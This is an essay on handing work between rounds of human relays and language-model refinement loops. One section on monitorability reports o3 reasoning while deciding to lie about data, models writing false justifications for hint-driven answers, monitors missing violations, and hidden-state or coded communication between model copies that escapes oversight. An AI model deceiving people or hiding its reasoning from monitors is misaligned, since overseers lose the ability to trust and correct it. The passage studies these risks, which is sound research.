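| Full transcript | All the text, including failed attempts | Nothing, if the same model reads it and it fits | Reading grows every round | Yes, but it may be very long |
| Bounded summary | What its writer thought important | Details and reasons the writer left out | Few tokens to read, some to write | Yes, quickly |
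| Files or shared memory | Raw results and notes too long for one window | In effect, whatever later workers fail to open | Tokens for searching and for the files opened | Yes, though there may be many files |
| Cached activations | The model's processed form of the text | Nothing for the same model; a different model needs a converter | Little reading, much storage | Only through the original text, if someone kept it |
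| Hidden states fed back | Intermediate results that the model never put into words | A written record of that work | Fewer steps and little or no text | Not without tools that translate them |

Developers can combine these options. They can also pass on earlier work through a model's weights by training the model on it. Most current agents use text for both memory and communication.

### What summaries lose

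Repeated summarising can lose a lot of information even when each summary is good. If a given fact has a 95% chance of being kept in each rewrite, it has about a 36% chance of remaining after twenty rewrites. A worker who writes a summary also has to guess which facts will matter later.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sudden loss of this kind. A model kept notes on how to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and rewrote the whole set at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without any notes. This is a single case, but it shows the danger of letting one worker replace everything. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues stored the notes as separate entries and made small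 changes to them.

Much of a long history may still be unnecessary. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of handling the history of agents that fix software bugs. The agent kept its full history, a model summarised the older parts, or a program replaced old tool outputs, such as file contents, with a placeholder and kept the agent's own reasoning and actions. Placeholders roughly halved the cost compared with the full history, and the agents solved about as many problems as they did with summaries. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, they solved 54.8% of problems with placeholders and 53.8% with the full history. Removing old outputs probably did little harm because the agent could reopen any file it needed.

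The reasons behind earlier work are harder to recover than its files. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* describes Engram, a system in which a series of agents designs computer systems. Each agent starts with an empty context. Before it finishes, it saves its code, scores and logs in an archive and writes a short research digest covering what it tried, what failed and why, and what to try next. The next agent reads the digest first and fetches from the archive only what it needs.

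One test problem was to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to many others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. In one run, the first design cost $772. The next agent reformulated the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, and the cost rose to $1,104. The following attempt failed, and the agent reported that it saw no opportunities. A fresh agent then read in the digest why the others had tried the reformulation, restricted the program to fewer connections to make it solvable, and cut the cost to $644. If the hand-off had contained only the best design and its score, the later agent would have had no reason to return to an idea that had raised the cost.

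Over ten runs, Engram's average cost was $662. An earlier system called Glia, which works in a single growing context, averaged $706, and the best published human design cost $626. With the newer model GPT-5.2, Engram averaged $622. The comparison with Glia suggests that fresh contexts with good notes can beat one long memory, at least when that memory gets cluttered. But Engram adds the fresh contexts, the digest and the archive together, so the averages don't separate their effects.

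Notes can also carry lessons from one task to the next. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) gave models a directory of readable files. After a model finished a writing task, a second model scored the text against criteria the first could not see and gave feedback. The first model turned this feedback into general advice and saved it. For instance, a complaint that the second paragraph lacked a certain kind of imagery became a principle about using that imagery. Before the next task, the first model listed the files, chose the relevant ones by name and read them.

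Gallego compared this with a procedure in which the model drafts, criticises and rewrites every answer. Three models each did three tasks in each of five categories. The models with files started at the level of a single unaided draft, and after two rounds of feedback they matched or exceeded the models that criticised every draft. They also used far fewer tokens, since self-correction typically doubles or triples the number needed for each task. In a longer series of twelve mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 with feedback and files, and 0.52 with neither. The second comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the files and how much from the feedback, and a model did the scoring. Choosing files by name may also stop working once there are thousands of them.

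For a chain that improves one answer, these results support passing on both a short summary and an archive. The summary should give the current answer, the reasons for its main choices, the failed attempts and why each failed, and the most promising next step. Workers should be able to add to the archive but not overwrite it, so that a bad summary does not destroy the only record. To test a summary, a builder can run the same next round twice, once from the summary and once from the full transcript. If the transcript leads to a clearly better answer, the summary has left out something useful.

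### Passing activations instead of words

Some researchers have had models exchange activations directly. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model could use. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, this gave answers that were about 3 to 5% more accurate on average than having the first model write a message for the second, and it took about half the time. Much of the time saved comes from the first model not having to write the message one token at a time.

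*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method closer to a chain of refinement. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all using the same model, worked on each problem in turn. Usually each agent in such a chain writes text for the next. In the new version, which needed no extra training, the first three fed their hidden states back into the model in place of words and passed their caches to the next agent, and only the solver wrote text. Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, this version used 71 to 84% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast. It was up to 14.6% more accurate than the baselines, which included a single model working alone and the team that exchanged text.

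Written reasoning sometimes works better than hidden states. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained the small model GPT-2 to replace its written reasoning with hidden states. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 97.0% on a logic task that required searching several possible paths, but fell from 42.9% to 34.1% on school mathematics problems. This may be because a hidden state can hold several paths at once, while arithmetic benefits from writing down exact intermediate results.

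So far, activation hand-offs have a stronger record on speed than on accuracy. These experiments also used problems that a model can finish in a few steps. Steiner's bottleneck concerns understanding that builds up over a long project. Testing it would require dozens of rounds on one hard problem, with the same total computation for text and activations. Activation hand-offs would also need a way to handle a growing cache, and there is no obvious way to trim one as a worker would delete a paragraph from written notes.

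### Whether people can read the hand-off

When one worker passes text to the next, anyone can read what it said. This matters for *monitorability*, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research (2026) warns that models that reason at length in hidden states, or agents that communicate through them, could quickly become much harder to monitor. It wants AI companies to regularly publish externally verified information on how far their architectures allow such hidden reasoning and communication.

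The readable record is less complete than it may seem. *Chain of thought* is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers usually reward the final answer and do not directly train the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore reveal things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave, which makes it useful to a monitor, a system that reads it and flags anything suspicious. But the reasoning may also be incomplete or unclear, since nobody trains it to be complete or clear. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a passage that OpenAI's model o3 wrote while deciding to lie about scientific data, which contains phrases such as "disclaim disclaim vantage".

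A model's written reasoning can be fluent and still leave out what decided its answer. The Brazilian business magazine Exame's article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented false justifications for those answers. These figures may overstate the problem, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it.

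More text can also make a monitor worse. In a security simulation that Exame reports, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or an explanation. AISI, which ran the test, points out that models from one family may share blind spots, and a plausible account of a bad action might also lead a monitor to excuse it. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that were not apparent from the actions alone. Until someone explains the difference, a checker in a chain should judge the answer before it reads the notes supporting it.

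The notes between rounds nevertheless have an advantage over reasoning within a round. Within a round, a model can use a hint without writing it down, because the hint is still in its context. A later worker that starts fresh has only the task and the notes, so anything an earlier round contributes has to pass through text that people can keep and read, even if they don't learn the writer's real reasons. But two copies of a model share everything that training has fixed, so a phrase that looks ordinary to a person could mean more to the next copy. To test for this, a person or a different model can reword the notes before passing them on. If the next worker then does much worse, the original wording contained information that readers had missed.

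AISI's recent results suggest that builders shouldn't count on models staying this readable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of overseeing AI were likely to change. AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers now typically use one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, so both the monitors and the people who rely on them are vulnerable to this change.

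Tools that translate activations into words may let people read part of an otherwise unreadable hand-off. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one method for doing this with Claude's activations. Such tools could be useful even for chains that pass on only text, because Anthropic has found an internal workspace in Claude that holds thoughts missing from its output. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translation into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Like a worker's notes, a translation is a kind of summary and may leave things out.

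How much speed to give up for readable notes depends on how the final answer will be checked. If the Lean compiler will verify a proof at the end, a misleading hand-off can waste computation but can't get an invalid proof accepted, as long as someone has checked that the formal statement is the intended one. Cached activations are then a reasonable way to save time. No such test exists for a plan to cut hospital waiting times or secure a computer network. People have to judge these plans partly by how the workers arrived at them, so the chain should pass on text and keep all of it.

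## What happened when people worked in relay

Experiments with people show how far a chain of workers can get when memory isn't passed from one to the next. Between September and November 2018, Ought ran the experiment closest to Christiano's ideas. In its Relay Game, programmers each spent ten minutes on problems that would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification.

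The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem, then made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this work took over the document and the code. A chain of players ended when one of them computed the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

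Ought recruited 103 volunteers. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. The table compares the time the relay took on those four with an estimate for one person working alone. It also lists two of the problems that nobody finished.

| Outcome | Rounds | Minutes in relay | Estimated minutes for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 3 | 30 | 27 |
| Solved | 4 | 40 | 24 |
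| Solved | 7 | 70 | 30 |
| Solved | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| Unsolved: *A Scoop of Blancmange* | 13 | 130 | 20 to 90 (range for all problems) |
| Unsolved: *Pandigital Step Numbers* | 41 | 410 | 20 to 90 (range for all problems) |

The four solved problems took 240 minutes in relay, about 1.7 times the estimated 141 minutes for someone working alone. This ratio understates the labour used, because it leaves out the other 44 hours, which players spent on problems they didn't solve. Some of those attempts came close, including an answer to *A Scoop of Blancmange* that was off by 0.00000001.

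### What held the players back and what helped

The longest chain was on *Pandigital Step Numbers*, a problem about numbers that contain every digit. The players' program tracked which digits a number had used, and the chain failed at least partly because one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The error was still there when the chain reached the last of its 41 players, after almost seven hours of work. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program, and the ten minutes each player had were too few for that.

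Notes caused similar trouble. One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, this player spent the whole ten minutes reading the problem and the notes, leaving no time even to rephrase them for the next person. The player compared this to returning to one's own project after a break and struggling because one hadn't taken notes.

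The same player made the most progress when the notes named a next step. For example, one problem about prime numbers required a fast test of whether a number is prime, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Such self-contained steps were not always available, usually when someone had to find a bug.

Players also found ways to shorten the reading. They labelled their contributions in square brackets and struck out dead ends, so newcomers could see what to skip. On the problem *Prime Triples Geometric Sequence*, some players spent their rounds tidying a messy document and writing down clear next steps. A reader of Ought's results suggested reserving one round in every few for someone who only organises the notes. The player recalled at least one document where participants had come up with the same plan.

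These results do not amount to a test of relay work, because Ought did not randomly assign people to work alone or in a chain, and the players had little practice at splitting up a problem for strangers. A few people also did much of the work, and only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five players. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on problems of this kind. The project's leader later said it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame. The leader had learned more about designing software for such work than about whether people can solve problems in pieces. Ought did not continue the experiment, and in 2019 it turned to trees, in which each participant saw only one subquestion.

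### Measuring the catch-up cost

Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan (2018), in *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving*, directly measured how much of each round people spend catching up. They arranged 168 students in 42 chains of four and gave each student 25 minutes to discover tools by combining simple items. An axe, for example, needs a handle, a sharpened stone and string. Every student after the first in a chain received the recipes for all the tools the previous student had made, but had to rebuild the tools before using them.

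Students spent 8.2 minutes on average, a third of the session, rebuilding the tools they had inherited, and those with more recipes took longer. Later students still got further. The second student in a chain made 3.3 more tools than the first, though the gain shrank by about 0.4 with each further student. Once students had caught up, they found a new tool roughly every 5.6 minutes, however many recipes they had inherited. The recipes therefore gave them a head start by saving many guesses on old tools, but did not make them better at finding new ones.

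Chains of people did better when there was less to learn. In *Growing knowledge culturally across generations to solve novel, complex tasks*, Tessler, Tsividis and colleagues (2021) had 80 people play ten simple video games in ten chains of eight, without telling them the rules. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the previous player's message and passed it on. The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later position in the chain added about 1.5 more. When one player did badly, the next often recovered and sometimes finished the whole game.

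Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from another experiment who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average person, in roughly the same number of lives. This is the best evidence that a series of people who exchange only text can match one person who works alone throughout. But the comparison counts lives, not the time spent reading and writing, and the two groups came from different recruitment sites. The rules of a small game also fit into a short message, whereas a half-finished program may not.

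### Building on an answer or starting afresh

A chain of workers should also be compared with the same number of people working separately. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) made this comparison in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In one experiment, six workers in turn tried to improve a description of a photograph, and voters decided after each round which version to keep. Six others wrote descriptions from scratch, and voters chose the best. Across 30 photographs, raters gave the chains' descriptions 7.9 out of 10 and the separate workers' 7.4. The chains' descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters against 241, and this difference was enough to explain the higher ratings. Extra length is useful in factual descriptions because it leaves room for more facts, but the result is weak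 evidence that later workers improved what was already there.

When the task was to invent company names, workers in a chain, who saw earlier suggestions, produced names with a mean rating of 6.4, against 6.2 for those who worked alone. But the separate workers produced the best name for four of the six companies. Seeing earlier ideas seemed to narrow the later ones. After the first worker in one chain put "chat" into all five names for an online chat company, the next two workers did the same. The separate workers in the corresponding positions used the word in three names out of fifteen.

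In the third experiment, 16 workers tried to read each of 12 blurred passages. Chains got 65% of the words right and separate workers 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One chain stalled at 30% because its early guesses were wrong but made some sense together. Its workers read "Please do not touch anything in this house" as an offer of help, and eight more workers barely changed that reading. Several people who saw the same passage without seeing earlier guesses read it almost perfectly.

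In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) tested when chains do better than people working separately, and when they do worse. They asked 48 people, in groups of eight, to find the best on/off setting for ten light bulbs. Each person could switch only three or six of the bulbs. In the easier puzzles, the bulbs barely affected each other, so a person could improve the setting one bulb at a time. Chains beat the best of eight separate people by about 200 points out of a possible 1,000 on these puzzles, because successive people could adjust different bulbs. In the harder puzzles, the value of each bulb depended on most of the others, and step-by-step improvement got stuck at mediocre settings. The best of eight separate people then scored about 100 points higher than the chains, because eight separate searches gave more chances of finding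 a good setting.

However, the scoring favoured the separate groups. Yahosseini and Moussaïd took the best of each group's eight answers but only the last answer from each chain, and a late player sometimes abandoned a good setting and failed to find a better one. In 11% of the cases where a change made things worse, players did not go straight back. A chain that saved its best setting would have avoided some of these losses, but only because the players could see the score of every setting.

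### Leaving an answer alone

Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of chain, called sequential collaboration, in which each person sees only the latest estimate and either changes it or keeps it. Wikipedia works in much the same way. Mayer and Heck (2025), in *Modeling dependent group judgments*, asked 703 people to place 62 cities on maps. Some formed 27 chains of 20, and the rest worked independently. After six people, the chains were more accurate than the average of six independent judgements, but after 20 there was no significant difference. Averaging keeps improving as more people join because their errors cancel out, whereas in a chain any person can make a good estimate worse.

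Much of the chains' early success seems to come from letting people leave an estimate unchanged. In three experiments, Mayer, Broß and Heck (*Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration*, 2023) found that people who knew more about the task changed estimates more often and improved them more. Those who knew less tended to leave estimates alone, so experts had more influence without anyone having to identify them. The final estimate was also better when the experts came late, because fewer people could then undo their work.

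Even a good chain may not end on its best answer. Miller and Steyvers (2011), in *The Wisdom of Crowds with Communication*, gave 172 students 17 questions that asked them to put ten items in order, such as rivers by length. Each student answered about half of them from scratch and started the others from the previous student's order. They counted the pairs of items in the wrong order, up to 45 per answer. Answers that started from another student's order had 9.8 such errors on average, compared with 14.4 for answers from scratch. The last answer in each chain averaged 7.1 errors and the best answer anywhere in the chain averaged 2.2, but nobody could have identified the best one without knowing the correct order. Combining all the answers in a chain gave 6.8 errors, slightly fewer than the last answer, while combining independent answers gave 8.0.

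### Passing on reasons as well as answers

When people pass on only their answers, the next person cannot tell a guess from a conclusion based on many tests. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, recruited 927 people online for 45 chains. Each person had to decide which of eight blocks belonged to a category, after seeing a somewhat unreliable machine test two, four or six of them. Everyone after the first also received the previous person's answers for all eight blocks, without reasons. Errors generally fell over the first few people and then levelled off, often before the chain had learned the category. In a mathematical model of the task, chains always reached the right answer if each person could pass on how likely they thought each possible category was.

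Explanations can also mislead. In an experiment in Lille, France, students slid weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two settings and their results. The average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of about 154, but the last students understood the wheel no better than the first.

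Students in another 14 chains also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved no faster. Speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies, but only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they ended up understanding that factor better, and the other one worse, than students who had inherited no theory.

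### Rules for a hand-off between people

It helps to put the next step at the top of the note and make it small enough to finish in one round. Ideally, the next person can follow the description without understanding the whole problem. For the prime-number problem, such a note might read: "Write a function that tells whether a number is prime. It should accept 1,000,003 and reject 1,000,001. You can ignore everything below." Relay players made most progress from steps of this kind.

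Before starting a long chain, organizers can check whether the rounds are long enough by timing a newcomer reading the notes. In the tool game, students who spent a third of their time catching up made progress, while relay players who spent all their time reading made none. If reading takes more than about half the round, organizers can lengthen the round or use the next one only to shorten and label the notes. The relay players tried such tidying rounds, but nobody has measured how much they help.

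People working in relay should hand over things that work, along with a way to test them. The students in the experiment by Edmiston and colleagues lost their 8.2 minutes because they received recipes instead of tools. A working program saves the next person from rebuilding it, and a few small cases with known answers might have exposed the faulty line in *Pandigital Step Numbers*. When a test fails and nobody can find the cause in one round, a single person should get several rounds in a row.

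These experiments suggest that people handing over work should keep observations separate from interpretations, listing the attempts and their results first, then any theory and the cases it has not been tried on. The students in Lille did just as well from results alone, and the chains that Whalen and colleagues ran stalled when people received verdicts without evidence. Marking doubtful points is useful but may not be enough. Little and colleagues asked workers to put an asterisk beside uncertain words, but workers in the chain that stalled at 30% kept the wrong guesses anyway. The researchers suggested hiding some of the guesses from later workers so that they would have to look at those words afresh.

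The experiments on sequential collaboration support telling workers that they may leave the answer as it is and putting the most knowledgeable people near the end. The task in those experiments was to estimate a single quantity or location, but in a long project an expert may be more useful at the start, when a wrong approach can waste every later round.

Yahosseini and Moussaïd saw late players lose good solutions, and Miller and Steyvers found much better answers partway through their chains than at the end. A relay should therefore save every version and let a worker replace the best one only if a test or a vote favours the new one. Where no test exists, it should combine several late versions.

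After seeing early guesses mislead later workers, Little and colleagues proposed that when the right approach is unclear, several people should start without seeing each other's work, and the most promising draft should then be continued. Showing each person more than one draft may also help. In an experiment with ten chains of people solving jigsaw puzzles, the number of pieces in place rose from one generation to the next when people saw three of their predecessors' unfinished puzzles, but not when they saw only one.

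## When language models improve their own answers

Relays are much cheaper to run with language models than with people. In the simplest version, a single model drafts, criticises and revises in a loop, much as in the olympiad procedure. Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers. The model's first draft divides the total by the length of the list, which fails when the list is empty. The model identifies this error when it criticises the draft, then adds a line to handle empty lists when it revises.

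### From Self-Refine to reasoning models

Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced this loop in 2023 as Self-Refine. It needs no training and no outside information, since the same model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports that it improved results by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found less encouraging results on reasoning problems such as school mathematics. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work as showing that models often failed to improve consistently without good feedback from outside.

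The two findings are compatible. The loop helps only if the model can detect faults in its draft that it failed to avoid while writing. It plausibly can when the fault is a clumsy paragraph or a forgotten special case. But if the model misapplied a theorem because it misunderstood it, the same misunderstanding will probably keep it from catching the error in review.

Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and much of this reasoning consists of trying an approach, checking it and switching to another. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the model Fable 5 took measurements, added logs and confirmed that a bug was gone before it reported success, without being instructed to. A modern model may therefore draft and criticize its answer several times before the first round ends, and a second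 round has to add something to that.

### Sequential refinement and Parallel-Distill-Refine

Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, tested whether it does. (Their lead author is Lovish Madaan, not the Aman Madaan of Self-Refine.) They treat a model as an operator that turns one answer into a better one:

s(t + 1) = M(x, s(t), C(t))

Here x is the task, s(t) is the current answer or set of answers, and M is the model. C(t) is a workspace, a text of limited length that can record agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. After each step, an operation D writes a new workspace from the new answers:

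C(t + 1) = D(x, s(t + 1)), with at most κ tokens in C(t + 1).

*Sequential refinement* is the plain chain with an empty workspace. The model receives the problem, the previous solution, and an instruction to treat that solution as unverified and improve it without starting from scratch. The researchers delete the reasoning that led to the solution, so each worker inherits only the finished text.

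In *Parallel-Distill-Refine*, the model writes several drafts in every round but the last. It writes them independently, from the same problem and workspace, then condenses them into a new workspace for the next round. The last round produces a single draft, which is the final answer. "Distill" here means summarising or selecting drafts, not training a model. Each new workspace replaces the old one, so the amount the model has to read doesn't grow from round to round.

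The method uses many tokens that never reach the final answer, and Madaan and colleagues therefore count two budgets:

B_seq = the sum of input and output tokens over the calls on the path to the final answer

B_total = the sum of input and output tokens over all calls

B_seq approximates how long the user waits, and B_total approximates how much the answer costs. Suppose a run has eight drafts in the first round, four in the second and one in the third, each 20,000 tokens long. Not counting the summaries, B_total is 260,000 tokens, but B_seq is only 60,000 because the drafts within a round can run at the same time. For a chain of 13 rounds with one draft each, both figures are 260,000.

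The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can mark them. OpenAI's o3-mini could use about 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call and about 49,000 tokens along the path to the answer. Its accuracy was averaged over 16 runs.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt | 76.9% | 73.5% |
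| Sequential refinement | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine | 86.7% | 82.9% |

Sequential refinement thus improved the answers without outside feedback, which was unexpected given the results of 2023. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra thinking that repeated calls allow, since each call to o3-mini in these tests was limited to 26,624 tokens.

With sequential refinement, Google's gemini-2.5-flash reached 90.4% on AIME 2024 after 17 rounds and about 442,000 sequential tokens. With Parallel-Distill-Refine, it reached 90.6% using 172,000 sequential tokens and the same total of 442,000, so the user waits less than half as long. Across all the settings tested, sequential refinement gave gemini-2.5-flash the best accuracy for a given total, whereas o3-mini did better with parallel drafts whether sequential or total tokens were held fixed.

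OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, and current models would leave little room for improvement on these problems. The experiments still show something useful about the hand-off.

### What the next draft inherits

Madaan and colleagues compared several ways of filling the workspace. The model could summarise all the drafts, grade them and keep the best, or keep two at random. On AIME 2025, with the largest reasoning budget, o3-mini scored 83.5% with a summary and 72.1% with random drafts. It scored about 72% in one long attempt too, so with random selection, 28 parallel drafts over three rounds gave almost no improvement. On AIME 2024 the differences were smaller, and for gemini-2.5-flash they nearly disappeared.

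In another test, the researchers used the known answers to choose which drafts to pass on. Accuracy was higher than with random selection when they passed on only correct drafts, and it fell sharply when they passed on only wrong ones, much more for o3-mini than for gemini-2.5-flash. Telling the models to treat earlier work as unverified evidently did not protect them enough. The same problem occurred when people on Mechanical Turk deciphered blurred passages, where an early misreading remained after eight more workers had worked on the text.

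Related work suggests that models copy too readily from their prompts. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *FROM HARM TO HELP*, showed reasoning models a correct worked solution to a similar problem before each AIME 2025 question. Accuracy dropped by roughly 6 to 16%, and by up to 35% with three examples. The models borrowed steps that suited the example but not the question. They recovered some of the loss when they reasoned with the example in view but wrote the final answer without it. The models were fairly small, and a solution to a similar problem differs from a draft answer to the same problem, but the result is a reason to let at least some workers start without seeing any earlier answer.

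Madaan and colleagues also examined four AIME 2024 questions that gemini-2.5-flash usually got wrong, using more rounds and 32 first drafts instead of 16.

| Question | Correct first drafts | Correct final answers before | Correct final answers with more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 32 | 7 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 32 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 3 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

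On the first question, the method succeeded where a majority vote would have failed, because 29 of the 32 drafts were wrong. The third question started with as many correct drafts, but the method brought no improvement. A rare correct draft helps only if the summary preserves it and the next worker recognises it as correct. When no draft was correct, the summary could contain only partial progress, and more computation did not help.

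Even with a limited workspace, a chain of workers can work through a large problem, as long as each worker can tell from the notes what to do next. Madaan and colleagues compare this to a result in computer science about machines with very little memory. Such a machine can determine whether two points in a huge network are connected by walking through it at random, although it can store little more than its current position.

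### Training a model inside the loop

Developers usually train reasoning models on single long attempts, so the models don't practise working from a summary of other drafts. Madaan and colleagues tried to close this gap for a model with eight billion parameters by using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct final answers. Half of each batch consisted of ordinary long attempts. The other half followed a small version of the loop, with four drafts, a short workspace and one refined answer, which determined the reward.

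Using Parallel-Distill-Refine, the model scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 and 65.8% on AIME 2025 after ordinary training, and 79.2% and 67.5% after mixed training. The best scores, 80.8% and 70.4%, came from a model that received mixed training after completing ordinary training. That model had more training overall, so the loop may not account for all of its gain of about five points. Its single long attempts also improved slightly, which suggests that practice at refining does not have to reduce a model's ability to solve problems in a single attempt.

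### With feedback and without it

Contest mathematics suits self-correction because a model can often work out the answer in a second way and compare the results. Lee and colleagues built the RefineBench benchmark to cover other kinds of work as well. It has 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them.

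The researchers tested 34 models, each of which gave a first answer and could then revise it four times. In one condition, the models received no feedback and could stop when they identified no further improvements. In the other, they received feedback after each attempt on which criteria they had failed.

| Model | First answer | After four revisions, no feedback | After four revisions, with feedback |
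|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The results in the right-hand column are flattering because the feedback came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 then used for marking. They show how well a model can use feedback based on the exact marking criteria, which few users can provide. The middle column gives a more realistic picture of how a model performs on its own.

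Lee and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist without advice on how to meet it, which helps to separate finding a fault from fixing it. The model's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one revision and reached 75.8% after four. Evidently, it could make most of the repairs once it had a list of what to repair. When models received only half of the criteria, they addressed those but made little progress on the others. A partial list therefore does not reliably prompt a model to think of the rest.

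DeepSeek-R1 seems to have mostly stopped looking for faults after its first answer. Its reasoning became 69.7% shorter. On a probability problem, it tried several approaches in the first round, but by the third it only confirmed that the existing solution was coherent and concluded that it needed no substantive changes.

Results varied somewhat between subjects. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both improved little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. A loop that works for one model and subject may therefore not work for another.

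### Twelve rounds of ideas, code and mathematics

Javaji and colleagues ran longer chains to test the effect of vague instructions. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and the small Llama 3.1 8B, each worked on 50 scientific ideas, 50 programming tasks and 50 hard mathematics problems for 12 rounds. Some chains used only a vague request such as "improve it", while others used a specific one, such as making an idea more practical or explaining each step of a proof in more detail. From the second round on, the prompt included the model's last answer and the instruction, but not the original task.

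Ideas changed most in the first few rounds and settled by about the fifth. Specific instructions worked but involved trade-offs. Asking for novelty made ideas more original early on but less feasible later, while asking for practicality brought Claude's ideas close to full marks for clarity and feasibility by the eighth round. Llama kept writing more without adding much. When Llama was asked for novelty, its last answers were over 16 times as long as its first, and fewer than one in ten of their phrases were new.

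Code got worse over successive rounds. In the chains that asked for speed, Claude's programs passed the tests in 90% of cases in the first round, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs grew more than fortyfold. At least some of this damage occurred because the workers weren't given the task. A worker who has never seen the specification can't know which parts of a program the tests depend on, and may remove them while trying to improve it. In Ought's formula, every worker receives the task, which avoids this problem.

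In mathematics, late rounds appeared to help. Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the 12 rounds, and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking for more detail on each step helped most, taking Claude to 76% and Llama to 82% in the final round. Vague requests also helped Llama, which ended at about 34% when told to improve its solution and 44% when told to make it better. Chains that asked for an alternative method mostly stayed below 20%. Writing out a step in full can expose a gap that a summary hides, so some improvement is plausible, but gains this large are hard to accept. When asked for more detail, Llama, an eight-billion-parameter model, finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on olympiad problems it no longer had access to. Another language model marked the answers, and it may have given credit to solutions because they were long and looked careful.

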